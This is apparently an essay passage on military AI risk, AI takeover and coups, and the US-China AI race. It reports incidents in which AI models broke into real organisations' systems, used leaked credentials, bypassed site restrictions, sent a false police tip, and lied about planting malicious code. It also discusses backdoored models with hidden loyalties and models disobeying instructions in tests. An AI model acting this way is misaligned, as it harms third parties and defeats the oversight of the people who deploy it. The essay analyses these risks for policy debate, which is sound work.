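In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped a sealed test environment and broken into the computers of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models (Fortune, 2026). This prompted Anthropic to search its own records. Its *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes three cases in which Claude models broke into real organisations, and the company later found a fourth. The models had been told to find a hidden piece of text on a fictional company's computer. Their instructions said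 they had no internet access, but a configuration error had given them access.

One model, Claude Mythos 5, published a malicious program in a public software library. Fifteen real systems installed it, and the model used a security company's leaked credentials to enter the company's database. Another, Claude Opus 4.7, identified its target as a real company but treated attacking it as part of the exercise. An unreleased model stopped after identifying its target as real, but it usually continued the attack when researchers reran the case.

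In July Anthropic mainly blamed the faulty setup, because the models had repeatedly described the internet as a simulation. In September it revised this judgement, finding that the models had explained away considerable evidence that their targets were real and recklessly kept pursuing the task. Researchers reran parts of the Mythos 5 case with clearer signs that the targets were real, and the model still attacked. It stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous.

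In the false alarm of 1979, data from an exercise looked like a real attack. The models made the opposite mistake and treated real targets as part of an exercise. An AI system that controlled weapons could do great harm by making this mistake.

Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (October 2026) describes milder cases on real websites, some run by US government agencies. For example, Claude submitted a form it should not have and reached data meant to be available only for a fee. Anthropic says the real-world effects were minimal. According to Search Engine Journal's *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests*, Anthropic attributes most of the behaviour to persistence, meaning that Claude worked around a restriction when it should have stopped.

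In the strangest case, Claude Haiku 4.5 sent the Philadelphia police a false tip about an unsolved homicide. It was working on example tasks on randomly chosen web pages and seems to have been making up sample text rather than trying to deceive anyone. The police system marked the tip as spam.

These cases are good evidence that capable models sometimes take harmful actions their operators did not intend, but much weaker evidence that models seek power. In the four break-ins, Anthropic found no goal beyond the assigned task, no coordination between models and no attempt by the models to hide their actions. Anthropic was assessing its own product, but it has given METR, an independent evaluator, access to investigate.

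That assessment did not cover a more troubling test by the UK AI Security Institute. Semafor reports that a Claude Mythos model used fake accounts to urge a software developer to accept malicious code, then lied by calling the code an innocent mistake. The institute was testing the model's ability to attack computer systems, so the deception may have served the assigned task. But the test shows that these models can cause harm even when they understand their situation.

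Researchers have seen models act on motives of their own, but in artificial scenarios. Anthropic describes tests in which models disobeyed instructions in order to protect another model or influence an evaluation. These tests show what a model can do under particular conditions, but they provide little evidence of how often those conditions arise.

Safety tests may even make models look worse than they are in ordinary use. In *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, Hsu and Arnesen (2026) compared how six models responded to warnings and restrictions in tests and in similar real situations. All six did better in real use. Telling a model that it was being evaluated made no significant difference, but telling it what the evaluation was for did. This is reassuring about everyday work, but it can't rule out the case that worries Carlsmith most, in which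 a system behaves well in real use too until it has a good chance of taking power.

### Warnings and corrections

Carlsmith calls early, containable misbehaviour a "warning shot", and hopes people will respond before more capable systems exist. People have responded to some extent. Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026) reports that both Anthropic and OpenAI paused some of their work. In October the Trump administration began requiring AI companies to notify anyone affected by such incidents, according to The Business Times' *Anthropic reports new AI misbehaviour on government sites and fake police tip*.

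Newer models also behave better in a simulated version of the Mythos 5 case, where Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1 were willing to take a severely harmful action about 30% of the time, compared with about 80% for Mythos 5. But detection was slow. The fourth break-in happened in January and came to light in August, and Anthropic took more than two months to discover the false police tip.

If observed misbehaviour falls, developers may have made the models safer, or the models may have become better at predicting what people will notice. Carlsmith expects more capable systems to produce fewer warnings either way. He also doubts that warnings are always enough. A scientist first calculated the greenhouse effect in 1896, but governments have still not solved climate change.

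### How competition cuts testing

Rendall and colleagues oppose a race between the United States and China partly because unsafe AI is quicker and easier to develop than safe AI. A race would leave less time for safety research and divert people and money from it. It would also encourage secrecy and make it harder for the two countries to cooperate on safety.

They add that the least cautious developer may determine the outcome for everyone. If ten developers each had an independent 5% chance of wrongly judging a dangerous system safe, the chance that at least one would do so would be about 40% (1 − 0.95<sup>10</sup>). A 2020 survey they cite found 72 projects in 37 countries aiming at artificial general intelligence, and the people behind several of them dismissed safety concerns. Most of these projects probably had no realistic chance of success, so the number of serious competitors is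 much smaller.

Armed forces have their own reasons to test weapons, since one that disobeys orders is useless to them. But ordinary tests find frequent faults more reliably than rare ones. Anthropic had regularly run cybersecurity tests, yet its checks before release did not reveal how severely its models could misbehave. Hegseth's plan to put new models in military hands within 30 days leaves little time for better testing. The danger of falling behind may or may not justify that haste.

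### Would an AI need to be given weapons?

Arming AI systems may make little difference to the likelihood of a takeover. An AI capable of defeating all of humanity could probably obtain weapons by hacking, buying or building them, so withholding them would not stop it. An AI that could not do this might also be too weak to defeat humanity with the weapons it was given.

The dilemma leaves out systems between these extremes. Carlsmith stresses that a system can be better than humans without being able to do anything it likes, and that its success would also depend on how strongly people resist. As an invented example, a system of intermediate ability might have a 1% chance of seizing power if it could use only an office network, and a 20% chance if it also ran drones and air defences. For an overwhelmingly capable system, the chances might be 95% and 96%. Withholding weapons would then cut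 the risk from the intermediate system by a factor of 20, but would barely reduce the risk from the overwhelmingly capable one.

Restrictions on military AI are therefore most useful if AI capabilities stay at an intermediate level for a long time. If capabilities pass through that level in a few months, the restrictions won't help for long. Carlsmith thinks serious risks can arise whether progress is fast or slow.

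Sienicki and Sienicki point out that AI can be hard to control even if it doesn't surpass people at everything, if many copies are in use or important decisions depend on it.

Military use would also make a dangerous system harder to withdraw. Anthropic stopped all its cybersecurity tests on the day it began reviewing them, with little effect on anyone else. An army that used the same model for air defence could not switch it off that day if enemy missiles were on the way. Commanders who suspected a fault would have to choose between a system they distrusted and no defence, and they might wait for better evidence until it was too late. This is the best reason to think military integration matters, because it applies even if the AI never seeks power.

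However, armed forces can isolate their networks and require a person to take a physical action before a weapon fires. A model in such a system may have fewer opportunities to cause harm than a commercial agent with access to the whole internet. All the 2026 break-ins happened over the open internet.

### Researchers' estimates of extinction from AI

A 2023 survey of 2,778 researchers by Katja Grace and her colleagues included questions about AI's worst outcomes. In its 2022 tournament, the Forecasting Research Institute asked about extinction caused by AI and also collected estimates for nuclear war. The table gives the median answers.

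| Group | Outcome | Estimate |
|---|---|---|
| AI researchers | AI causes extinction or similarly severe, permanent disempowerment | 5% |
| AI researchers asked a different version | The same outcome because humans cannot control AI | 10% |
| Tournament specialists | AI causes extinction by 2100 | 3% |
| Superforecasters | AI causes extinction by 2100 | 0.38% |

The two answers from AI researchers show how unstable such estimates are. Losing control is only one of the ways AI could cause extinction or disempowerment, so it can't be more likely than all of them combined. Yet the median was twice as high among researchers asked specifically about loss of control. The researchers who responded may also differ from those who did not.

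The tournament allows a better comparison because the same groups judged both dangers. Specialists' and superforecasters' estimates of the extinction risk from AI differed by a factor of eight, but both groups thought AI was about five times as likely as nuclear war to cause extinction. The tournament ended before ChatGPT was released, so their views may have changed considerably since.

None of these figures measures the risk from military AI. An AI takeover could begin in a civilian laboratory, so someone who thinks a takeover is 5% likely may also believe that keeping AI out of the armed forces would barely reduce that chance.

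### Coups without soldiers

Even if the control problem were solved and machines always obeyed, the people commanding them could still use them to seize power. Rendall and colleagues warn that even if the United States won sole control of superintelligence, the country could fall under the rule of its own dictator.

Coups have often failed because people refused to carry them out. In August 1991, Soviet hardliners tried to seize power in Moscow, but elite troops would not storm the Russian parliament and the coup collapsed within days. On 3 December 2024, South Korea's president, Yoon Suk Yeol, declared martial law and sent soldiers to the National Assembly. Many of them held back. Lawmakers got in, voted to end martial law, and forced him to lift it about six hours after he declared it.

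In *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argue that AI could remove this obstacle in three ways, which a plot might combine.

A head of state could openly replace soldiers and officials with AI systems that obey only him. Or someone at an AI company could secretly train models to serve him. The models would pass the armed forces' tests, enter service and later help him seize power. They might also pass on this hidden loyalty to successors they helped build. A few people in a company or government could also keep the most capable AI to themselves and use it to plan, hack and design weapons far better than anyone trying to stop them.

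There is some evidence that hidden loyalties are technically possible. In 2024, Evan Hubinger and colleagues at Anthropic trained models to misbehave only under certain conditions, and standard safety training failed to remove the behaviour. But it is much easier to train a model to respond to a simple trigger than to stay loyal to a person in complicated situations, and no military system is known to have such a loyalty.

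Copies of one model are also more likely than soldiers to all obey or all refuse. If a plan needs 100 officers and each has an independent 5% chance of refusing, the chance that all obey is below 1%. If it needs 100 copies of a model that respond identically, and the model has a 5% chance of refusing, the chance that all obey is 95%. Real officers influence one another, so their refusals are not independent, and a coup might survive a few of them. Still, by testing one copy, a plotter can learn much more about how the other 99 would respond than he could learn about 99 officers.

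Courts, legislatures, police forces and regional governments would remain obstacles because they could resist, perhaps with AI of their own. But the plotters would not need to automate the whole army. Davidson and his co-authors note that past coups have succeeded with a few battalions when other forces did not intervene.

A stronger objection is that robots need fuel, ammunition and repairs, and a new government needs people to run the country. In March 1920, troops seized Berlin for Wolfgang Kapp, and the elected government fled. Workers then held a general strike, senior civil servants refused to cooperate, and Kapp gave up after five days. To avoid the same outcome, a modern plotter would need AI that could also do much of the work of officials, engineers and drivers. Armed forces will probably have enough machines to storm a parliament long before a government can do without its workers.

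Dividing contracts among several suppliers makes it harder for an insider at one company to control the armed forces, as long as no single supplier's systems are enough to seize the capital. It protects much less against a president or defence minister, who can give orders to all of them.

Davidson and his co-authors therefore also recommend that AI companies and governments forbid their systems to help with a coup, have independent experts check them for hidden loyalties, and keep records of how people use the most capable models. They say several institutions should have access to such models, and no small group should control most military AI.

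A rule that military AI must refuse illegal orders would be hardest to apply when it was most needed. South Korea's constitution allows a president to declare martial law, so when Yoon declared it, a machine told to follow only lawful orders would have had to determine within minutes whether he had exceeded his powers. A narrower rule, such as one barring AI systems from helping to keep elected lawmakers out of their chamber, would be easier to follow. Armed forces may resist even that, since the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic was partly about whether a supplier's AI may refuse orders.

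### Losing influence without a coup

People could also lose power gradually. In *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), Jan Kulveit and his colleagues argue that governments and companies serve people partly because they need them as workers, customers, taxpayers and soldiers. If AI does more of the work and generates more of the state's revenue, institutions will have less reason to serve people. Each decision to replace people with AI may be voluntary and save money, and competitors will put pressure on those who hold back. Companies could then use their profits to win political support for further automation.

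This argument has some historical support. In 1918 Britain gave the vote to nearly all men over 21, partly because millions who had fought in the First World War had been unable to vote. A government that can defend itself with machines has less need to reward its citizens for military service.

However, a state that needs its citizens less does not always ignore them. Norway earns enormous sums from oil and is still a democracy. But it was a democracy before it found oil, and its judges, soldiers and officials are still people who can object. Norway is evidence that sound institutions can survive sudden wealth, but weaker evidence that they would survive if AI replaced the people who run them.

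A loss of influence can also be hard to see because formal powers may not change. For instance, officers who have only seconds to check each target still formally approve every strike. Kulveit's group wants researchers to measure how much influence people retain over the economy, culture and government, so that they can notice a decline while it can still be reversed. Sienicki and Sienicki add that delegating decisions is not in itself a catastrophe if people can still take them back or replace the system.

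### What would make it permanent

Permanent rule would require a very low yearly risk of collapse. A regime with a 2% chance of collapsing each year has an even chance of lasting about 34 years. To have an even chance of lasting a thousand years, it would need a yearly risk of about 0.07%.

Dictatorships fall when the ruler dies, allies betray him, people revolt or a foreign army wins. AI could reduce several of these risks. Systems instructed to preserve the ruler's policies could keep enforcing them after his death, machines that follow orders could replace disloyal generals, and surveillance could expose a revolt before it began. But the regime would still face foreign rivals unless it conquered or controlled them, so a tyranny in one country is much less likely to be permanent than one that rules the world.

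The machines could also fail the regime, because rules that a founder wrote for one century might work badly in the next. If he let his successors change the AI, they could fight over who controlled the changes, as courtiers once fought over who controlled a young king. If he forbade all changes, nobody could correct the system's mistakes.

Rule by machines might be harder to reverse because software doesn't age and can keep many copies of itself. Carlsmith suggests that people might then have to choose between sharing power and a drastic measure such as shutting down the internet. But software still needs electricity, chips and repairs. As long as people supply these, they can resist by withholding them, and they would lose that power only once machines could run mines, power stations and chip factories on their own.

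Armed forces can protect their ability to change course long before that. They can keep weapons that work without AI, train people to use them, and hold regular exercises with the AI switched off to test whether commanders can still command without it.

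## Does a country's survival depend on winning the AI race?

Many people who worry that AI could escape human control still want their own country to build the most powerful systems first, because they are more afraid of a rival building them first. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argued for this at length in June 2024 in *The Free World Must Prevail*, part of his essay series *Situational Awareness*. He wrote that in the race to AGI "the free world's very survival will be at stake". He expected AGI to lead quickly to superintelligence (AI far more capable than any person), and thought that states that had it would completely dominate those that didn't.

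The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission advises Congress, and its job is to report on what trade with China means for American security, according to its *2024 Executive Summary* (2024). In November 2024, it recommended a "Manhattan Project-like program" to acquire AGI, the first of its 32 proposals to Congress, MeriTalk reported.

American leaders now use similar language, and Arbel and Tokson (2026) collect several examples in *The AI Race Isn't Real*. The White House said in its 2025 AI Action Plan that the country is racing for "global dominance". Vice President JD Vance worried that if America paused, it could end up "enslaved to P.R.C.-mediated A.I.", meaning AI under Chinese control. Senator Chuck Schumer, a Democrat, warned of falling behind China economically, militarily and scientifically. Rendall and colleagues quote Donald Trump from a September 2026 news report: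 "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!"

Schumer's warning is not a national-survival claim. A country can fall behind for decades and stay independent, as Britain has since 1945. Vance and Aschenbrenner do mean the loss of independence, and Aschenbrenner supplies an argument for it. It needs four premises:

1. AI can give a state a decisive military advantage.
2. The first state to gain that advantage keeps it long enough to use it.
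3. A rival that had it would end other countries' independence.
4. Racing prevents more harm than it causes.

### A decisive advantage

Aschenbrenner's main example is the 1991 Gulf War. Iraq had the world's fourth-largest army, but the American-led coalition was 20 to 30 years ahead in technology and won the ground war in 100 hours. The coalition lost 292 people and 31 tanks, while Iraq lost at least 20,000 people and more than 3,000 tanks. Aschenbrenner thinks a lead of one to three years in superintelligence could be as decisive, because billions of automated researchers and engineers could fit a century of military progress into less than a decade.

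If AI did speed up military research that much, Aschenbrenner would probably be right about the battlefield. But winning battles doesn't necessarily end a country's independence. The US-led coalition drove Iraq out of Kuwait in 1991, but Saddam Hussein stayed in power for another 12 years. In 2003 the United States took Baghdad in three weeks and then fought insurgents for more than eight years. Iraq also had no nuclear weapons to deter an invasion. Aschenbrenner expects superintelligence to overcome a nuclear deterrent too, but Fearon doubts that it would.

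Countries have lost their independence before after falling behind in technology. In *Debunking the AI Arms Race Theory* (2021), Paul Scharre, the former Pentagon official who described flash wars, notes that Europe, China and India each produced between a quarter and a third of the world's manufactured goods in 1790. By 1900 Europe's share was 62%, China's 6% and India's less than 2%, and by 1914 Europeans occupied or controlled over 80% of the world's land. But the gap opened over a century, and latecomers could close it. Japan began to industrialise in earnest only after 1868, kept its independence and defeated Russia in 1905.

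Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist at George Washington University, argues that countries often led past industrial revolutions by spreading a general-purpose technology, such as electricity, through their whole economies, rather than by monopolising the newest inventions (Wang, 2025, *Jeffrey Ding on the Diffusion of AI Technology*). He also finds that China is much worse at spreading technology than most accounts imply, as Lawfare notes. If he is right, training engineers and getting AI into ordinary factories may matter more than building the first AGI.

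Ding's evidence bears less directly on Aschenbrenner's claim than it may seem. Ding (2023) told the Senate that his argument is mainly about long-term economic growth and has less bearing on other ways AI could affect national security. A weapon can matter long before the technology behind it has spread through an economy, as the atomic bomb did in 1945. Past technologies also needed people to install them, whereas machines that could do their own engineering might spread much faster. The premise is therefore plausible for superintelligence but weak for the chatbots, drones and targeting software that armed forces use today.

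### How long a lead lasts

The United States was the only country with nuclear weapons for four years, until the Soviet Union tested a close copy of an American bomb in August 1949, partly because spies had passed on the design. AI may be harder to keep secret. Google published the design behind modern language models in 2017, and OpenAI used it to overtake Google. In September 2024 OpenAI released o1, its first model trained to reason at length before answering, without explaining how it worked. Arbel and Tokson point out that the Chinese company DeepSeek released a comparable model four months later, because rivals now knew the approach worked. The Chinese model that matched Anthropic's restricted Mythos Preview at building cyberattacks took about five months.

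Companies can also train a model on a rival model's answers, a method called distillation. Anthropic accused DeepSeek and two other Chinese companies of collecting more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. Distillation keeps a follower close to the leader but doesn't by itself put it ahead, because another company must first build the better model.

China could close the gap completely through theft. Aschenbrenner himself wrote in 2024 that China could easily infiltrate American AI companies. He thought a spy could explain the key methods in a one-hour call, or steal a finished model's parameters so that China wouldn't have to train the model itself. China would still need chips and power to run many copies, but he noted that in a decade it had built about as much electricity capacity as the United States has in total. If the United States races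 without much better security, it could therefore speed up China's progress almost as much as its own.

Some technological leads have lasted for decades. Arbel and Tokson cite stealth aircraft and the machines that print the most advanced chips. Both depend on factories and on manufacturing skills learned through long practice, which are harder to copy than software. Arbel and Tokson consider AI that improves itself the strongest argument for a lasting lead in AI. AI coding tools already do much of the engineering at AI companies, and Rendall and colleagues think this may be an early stage of self-improvement.

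Self-improvement could turn a five-month lead into a large advantage. Suppose a follower always reaches the leader's level five months late. If capability doubles every ten months, the leader is about 1.4 times as capable as the follower (2<sup>0.5</sup>). If self-improvement cuts the doubling time to one month, the same delay makes the leader 32 times as capable (2<sup>5</sup>). However, there is no agreed unit of capability, and Arbel and Tokson expect shortages of chips and electricity to slow self-improvement before it goes that far.

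Even a large lead is temporary unless the leader stops everyone else from catching up. Arbel and Tokson see only three ways to stop a country such as China: conquer it, destroy its ability to do AI research and keep watching it, or threaten it with annihilation until it submits. Aschenbrenner hopes for a deal instead. Once an American victory was certain, the United States would promise not to interfere in China's affairs and would share the peaceful benefits of AI, and China would accept limits on dangerous AI. But China would have the most reason to attack when it learned that it was certain to lose.

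If leads are short, losing is less dangerous too, because the leaks that would help China catch up with the United States would also help the United States catch up with China.

### What China might do with a lead

Aschenbrenner admits that he doesn't know what China's leaders intend, and infers the danger from how they rule. They have held about a million Uyghurs in camps, crushed Hong Kong's freedoms and built mass surveillance, and they openly aim to take Taiwan. This is good evidence that they would use AI to tighten their control at home, and that Taiwan's independence is in danger. It is much weaker evidence that they would try to govern the United States, a nuclear-armed country of some 340 million people across an ocean.

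There is also evidence that China is not racing for superintelligence. Rendall and colleagues see neither the secrecy nor the strict technology controls of the nuclear arms race, and little in China's public conduct to suggest that it wants to build superintelligence first. They quote the researcher Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh's conclusion that the story of such a race is "almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors". However, they limit their own judgement to what China says and does in public, which would look much the same if it had a secret programme. They also cite a 2025 report that people in China had begun to talk about superintelligence.

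The original Manhattan Project is an awkward precedent. American scientists began it largely because they feared a German bomb. In late 1944, investigators travelling with the Allied armies found papers showing that Germany was nowhere near having one, and the project went on anyway. Nobody could have known in 1942 how far Germany was from a bomb, so starting the project was a reasonable precaution. But governments that set up such programmes should decide in advance what evidence would make them slow down.

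Whether China is racing is a separate question from what it would do with a decisive advantage, because a country can gain an advantage without seeking it and then exploit it. The United States had a nuclear monopoly after 1945 and did not use it to end Soviet independence, which is mildly reassuring. But this is weaker evidence than it seems, because the American arsenal was small at first, the public was tired of war, and the country was a democracy.

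Chinese leaders can apply the same reasoning to the United States. They read that Washington seeks global dominance, and China Daily (2024), a state newspaper, reported the Commission's Manhattan Project proposal within ten days. If a rival's intentions cannot be known and a decisive advantage would be fatal to the loser, then China's survival also depends on beating the United States. The two countries cannot both win, so they cannot both become safe by following this argument.

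Most countries cannot win the AI race. Estonia and Taiwan will not build the first superintelligence, yet the claim that national survival is at stake is most realistic for places like them, which have a powerful neighbour that disputes their borders or their right to exist. Their independence depends on allies, geography and how well they use technology that others invented. Ukraine has held off a much larger army partly with cheap drones and commercial satellite images.

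### Threatening to sabotage the winner

*Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety, the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, then head of Scale AI, proposes that states could deter one another from trying to win the race. If one state made a bid for sole control of superintelligence, its rivals would sabotage the project, first with cyberattacks and, if necessary, with attacks on data centres. Each state would expect this and hold back. The paper calls this arrangement Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the Cold War's mutual assured destruction. It warns that in an unrestrained race, officials might accept a risk of more than 10% of losing control of AI rather than fall behind.

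The proposal has an advantage over nuclear deterrence, because a state could carry out the threat without killing millions of people. Physical attacks can also cause long delays. Six months after Iranian drones hit Amazon's data centres in the Gulf, some were still out of service.

Rendall and colleagues doubt that the threat would be believable. Cyberattacks might not stop a project. China and the United States both have nuclear weapons, so if either bombed the other's data centres, it could start the war that deterrence is supposed to prevent. They find it hard to imagine either country taking that risk over work that looked harmless. But they allow that one of them might if its rival's AI were visibly improving itself at great speed, and they recall that the United States risked nuclear war over Soviet missiles in Cuba.

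Those missiles showed up clearly in photographs. A bid for superintelligence might not, because the same data centre can train a customer-service model or a weapons designer, and progress may come from a new algorithm that satellites can't detect. A state could misread its rival and attack too early, or wait for proof and act too late. Bombing one site would also leave intact any copies of the model that had been stolen or hidden elsewhere.

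If the threat worked, nobody could win the race, so there would be little point in running it. If it didn't, both countries would still have to worry about an attack when they were close to winning. Aschenbrenner also expects this danger, writing that the incentives for first strikes will initially be "tremendous".

### Whether there is an arms race

Scharre argued in 2021 that military competition over AI was real but did not amount to an arms race. He used the political scientist Michael Wallace's 1979 definition, in which two or more rivals of roughly equal strength raise their military spending abnormally fast at the same time, because of each other. Wallace put normal spending growth at 4% to 5% a year after inflation, and growth in arms races at more than 10% and sometimes 20% to 25%.

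AI spending was far too small to meet that test. Scharre cited an estimate that the Pentagon spent $5 billion on AI research and development in 2020, about 0.7% of its budget. In a later interview with Rodriguez, he put AI's share at roughly 1%.

The Pentagon's latest request is much larger. The Department of War's *Fiscal Year 2027 Mandatory Budget Overview* (2026) lists $48.9 billion for AI, nearly all of it for computing infrastructure, and another $53.6 billion for drones, defences against drones and supporting logistics. Breaking Defense's *Pentagon officials broadly detail $55 billion drone plan under DAWG* (2026) reports that the budget of the Pentagon's autonomous warfare group would rise from $225.9 million to $54.6 billion, about 240 times as much.

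| | 2020 estimate | 2027 request |
|---|---|---|
| AI spending identified | $5 billion | $48.9 billion |
| Total defence budget | Over $700 billion | $1,450 billion |
| AI's share | About 0.7% | About 3.4% |

The older AI figure covers research, while the newer one covers mainly data centres and chips and leaves out any AI spending in the regular part of the budget. Despite these differences, AI's share has probably grown several times over.

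Most of this money is still a request. By 14 October Congress had not approved the $350 billion package that contains it, and the House had offered $60 billion, mostly for munitions and current wars, according to MeriTalk's *Hegseth Ties Autonomous Warfare Plans to Uncertain Reconciliation Funding* (2026). A Senate committee's bill includes $6.2 billion for drones and counter-drone systems, according to MeriTalk's *Senate Panel Seeks to Shift Nearly $69B in Defense Funding to Regular Appropriations*.

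If Congress approved everything, the whole defence budget would rise by 42%, according to a Pentagon official cited by Janes. That is far above Wallace's threshold, though much of the increase would pay for missiles, ships, minerals and barracks. Wallace's definition also requires at least two countries, and China's official defence budget has recently grown by only about 7% a year. The official figure omits some military spending, and there is no reliable public number for China's spending on military AI. The United States may be about to race, but there is no good evidence yet that two countries are racing.

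American chip policy doesn't look like an all-out race either. Rendall and colleagues point out that Washington has repeatedly loosened its export controls and lets Nvidia sell its powerful H200 chips to China under certain conditions. A government that believed its survival depended on winning would probably not let its rival buy them. Supporters reply that the sales keep China dependent on American suppliers.

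Scharre prefers to call the situation a security dilemma, in which the steps one state takes to protect itself make others less secure. Germany developed poison gas in the First World War partly because it feared French work on gas. Both sides used it, and soldiers suffered more without either side gaining much. Scharre fears that states could automate their forces to keep up with one another until people could no longer control the pace of war.

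He also warns that merely believing in a race can lead armed forces to skip tests. Haste can have the same effect even without a rival. Under pressure to stay on schedule, the Pentagon's V-22 aircraft programme ran only 33 of 103 planned tests of a dangerous airflow problem. In April 2000 that problem caused a crash that killed 19 people.

### When racing pays

Suppose, as an invented example, that racing raises a country's chance of winning by 10 percentage points and the chance of a disaster, such as losing control of AI, by 2 points. On average, racing then avoids 10% of the harm of losing and adds 2% of the harm of the disaster. It is worthwhile only if the disaster is less than five times as bad as losing (10 ÷ 2 = 5).

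Whether losing the AI race is an existential threat depends on what the speaker means by "existential". In the table, the disaster is human extinction, and losing the race is assumed to always lead to the outcome in the first column.

| What losing means for the United States | Whose lives count | Extinction compared with losing | Does racing pay? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone in the country dies | Everyone alive today | About 24 times as bad | No |
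| Everyone in the country dies | Americans only | Equally bad | Yes |
| The country loses its independence but its people survive | Everyone alive today | Far more than 24 times as bad | No |
| The whole world falls under permanent tyranny | Everyone, including future generations | Perhaps equally bad | Yes |

The figure of 24 is the world's population divided by America's. Someone who fears the loss of American independence and counts everyone's life should therefore oppose this race, while someone who fears a permanent world tyranny might support it. A speaker who calls both dangers existential without distinguishing them makes losing look as bad as extinction, so racing seems worth almost any risk.

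But losing a race does not always lead to subjugation. Suppose there is a 50% chance that AI gives the winner a decisive advantage, a 50% chance that such an advantage lasts, and a 50% chance that a winner with a lasting advantage uses it to subjugate others. Only one lost race in eight then ends in subjugation. Raising the chance of winning by ten percentage points lowers the chance of subjugation by 1.25 points but raises the chance of disaster by 2 points. Racing is now the worse choice in every row of the table, including the two where the outcomes are equally bad. If each step has a 60% chance instead, the chance of subjugation falls by 2.16 points, and racing is slightly better in those two rows. Nobody knows these probabilities well enough to tell 50% from 60%.

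The other side's reaction also matters. Werner (2024) argues in *The AI Arms Race Isn't Inevitable* that if Chinese leaders believed falling behind meant permanent subjugation, they would try to catch up or to stop the technology, perhaps by moving against Taiwan and its chip factories. If China sped up in response, the American gain might shrink to 2 points and the added danger might grow to 4. Racing would then be worthwhile only if the disaster were less than half as bad as losing.

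Aschenbrenner would reject the assumption that racing adds danger. He thinks a two-year lead would make AI safer, because the leader could spend six months of it on safety work and still be ahead, whereas a two-month lead would leave no time for that. If so, racing lowers both risks. This is the best argument for racing, but it depends on getting far ahead and then being willing to slow down. Rendall and colleagues see little sign that the Trump administration would slow down. The Decoder's *US Congress pushes for Manhattan Project-style AGI program to outpace China* reports that the Commission itself described the two countries as "neck and neck" across important technologies. If that is also true of AI, a faster race would produce the close contest that Aschenbrenner considers most dangerous.

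Some ways of staying ahead don't require building AI faster. Aschenbrenner and Werner disagree about racing, but both consider it essential to stop China from stealing the parameters of American models. If better security raised America's chance of staying ahead by even 3 percentage points without adding to the chance of disaster, it would be worth having in every row of the table.

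## What does talk of existential threat do to policy?

People who believe their survival is at stake accept measures they would otherwise refuse. In 2020 governments ordered healthy people to stay at home for weeks, which few voters would have tolerated during an ordinary flu season. Leaders who present military AI as a matter of survival may likewise persuade others to waive tests, spend more or keep secrets, but they may equally persuade them to stop building it.

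### How an issue becomes a matter of survival

Barry Buzan, Ole Wæver and Jaap de Wilde set out the theory of securitisation in *Security: A New Framework for Analysis* (1998). Securitisation begins when a speaker with some authority declares that something people value, usually their state, faces a threat to its existence. The declaration is only an attempt at securitisation until an audience accepts it. The speaker can then take measures that normal politics would not allow.

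In Hegseth's AI strategy of January 2026, he is the speaker, American military power is the thing under threat, and the exceptional measure is a board that can waive any requirement not set by statute. The audience is harder to identify. Officers have to follow his orders whether or not he convinces them, but he needs Congress to approve his budget.

The audience is also a weak point in the theory. *‘Securitization’ revisited*, a review of the research, notes that Buzan and his colleagues never made clear how to tell when an audience has accepted a claim, or which audience counts. In 2003 Tony Blair failed to convince the British public that invading Iraq was necessary, but he could go ahead because Parliament voted for the war.

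Whether an audience accepts a claim has little to do with whether it is true. George W. Bush persuaded most Americans that Saddam Hussein had weapons of mass destruction ready for use, but Saddam had none. Winston Churchill warned about German rearmament for much of the 1930s, but his own party largely ignored him. Showing that Amodei or Hegseth is securitising AI therefore explains how he persuades people, but we still have to check whether he is right.

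### The same words for opposite policies

Senator Sanders wants a pause because he fears for humanity, while the Pentagon's Cameron Stanley rejects one because he fears for the United States. Nathan Sears, a Canadian political scientist, built his 2023 doctoral thesis on this difference. In national securitisation, as he called it, a rival endangers the nation, and the remedy is to become stronger. In humanity securitisation, the technology itself endangers everyone, and the remedy is for rivals to restrain themselves together.

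Sears studied the 1940s attempt to put atomic energy under international control, the negotiation of the Biological Weapons Convention and the politics of AI since 2014. He concluded that great powers act against a threat to humanity when they agree that it exists and matters most, but that each puts its own power first when they fear each other more. In 1946 the United States proposed an international authority over atomic energy, the Baruch Plan. The Soviet Union refused to stop building a bomb until America gave up its own, which America would not do first, and by 1949 both countries had the bomb.

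A critique of Aschenbrenner on an online forum applied this distinction to *Situational Awareness*. It counted 31 mentions of national security in the essays and six of humanity. It also found that of seven uses of "existential", one clearly refers to the danger of AI to humanity and three to a race with China. Such counts can show what Aschenbrenner emphasises but not that he is wrong. He also believes that an American victory would protect everyone.

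The critique has a better argument about what would happen if he convinced the government. He wants the United States to build a lead and then use part of it for safety work. But officials who see AI as a matter of national survival may never feel far enough ahead to slow down. They may also keep the work secret, which would shut out the independent scientists most likely to tell them when to stop.

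Appeals to humanity's survival have their own dangers. In *Existential security*, a response to Sears's earlier work, Hobson and Corry (2023) use the subtitle to ask whether policy based on such appeals would safeguard humanity or globalise power. For example, a worldwide ban on dangerous AI might require inspectors with access to every large data centre, and whoever commanded the inspectors would be very powerful.

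### From alarm to rules

After leaders declare a threat, officials have to write rules to address it. In *From Abstract Threats to Institutional Realities*, Guo and Zhang (2026) compared how the European Union, the United States and China did this for AI. They collected official texts from 2023 to 2025, including the EU's AI Act, President Biden's executive order on AI and China's Global AI Governance Initiative. They then used a program to record which terms appeared together within a span of 15 words.

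Common words often meet by chance, so Guo and Zhang used a score that corrects for this:

score = log<sub>2</sub>[P(x,y) ÷ (P(x) × P(y))] ÷ −log<sub>2</sub> P(x,y)

Here P(x) is the share of windows that contain the word x, and P(x,y) is the share that contain both words. The score is 0 if two words appear together as often as expected by chance, and 1 if they only ever appear together. Suppose "safety" and "health" each appear in 10% of windows. By chance, they would appear together in 1%. If they appear together in 5%, the score is 2.32 ÷ 4.32, or 0.54.

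| Texts | Words most closely tied to "safety" | How Guo and Zhang interpret this |
|---|---|---|
| European Union | Health (0.52), security (0.32) | AI is a product to certify before sale |
| United States | Robustness (0.38), reliability (0.34) | AI is a system to test and improve |
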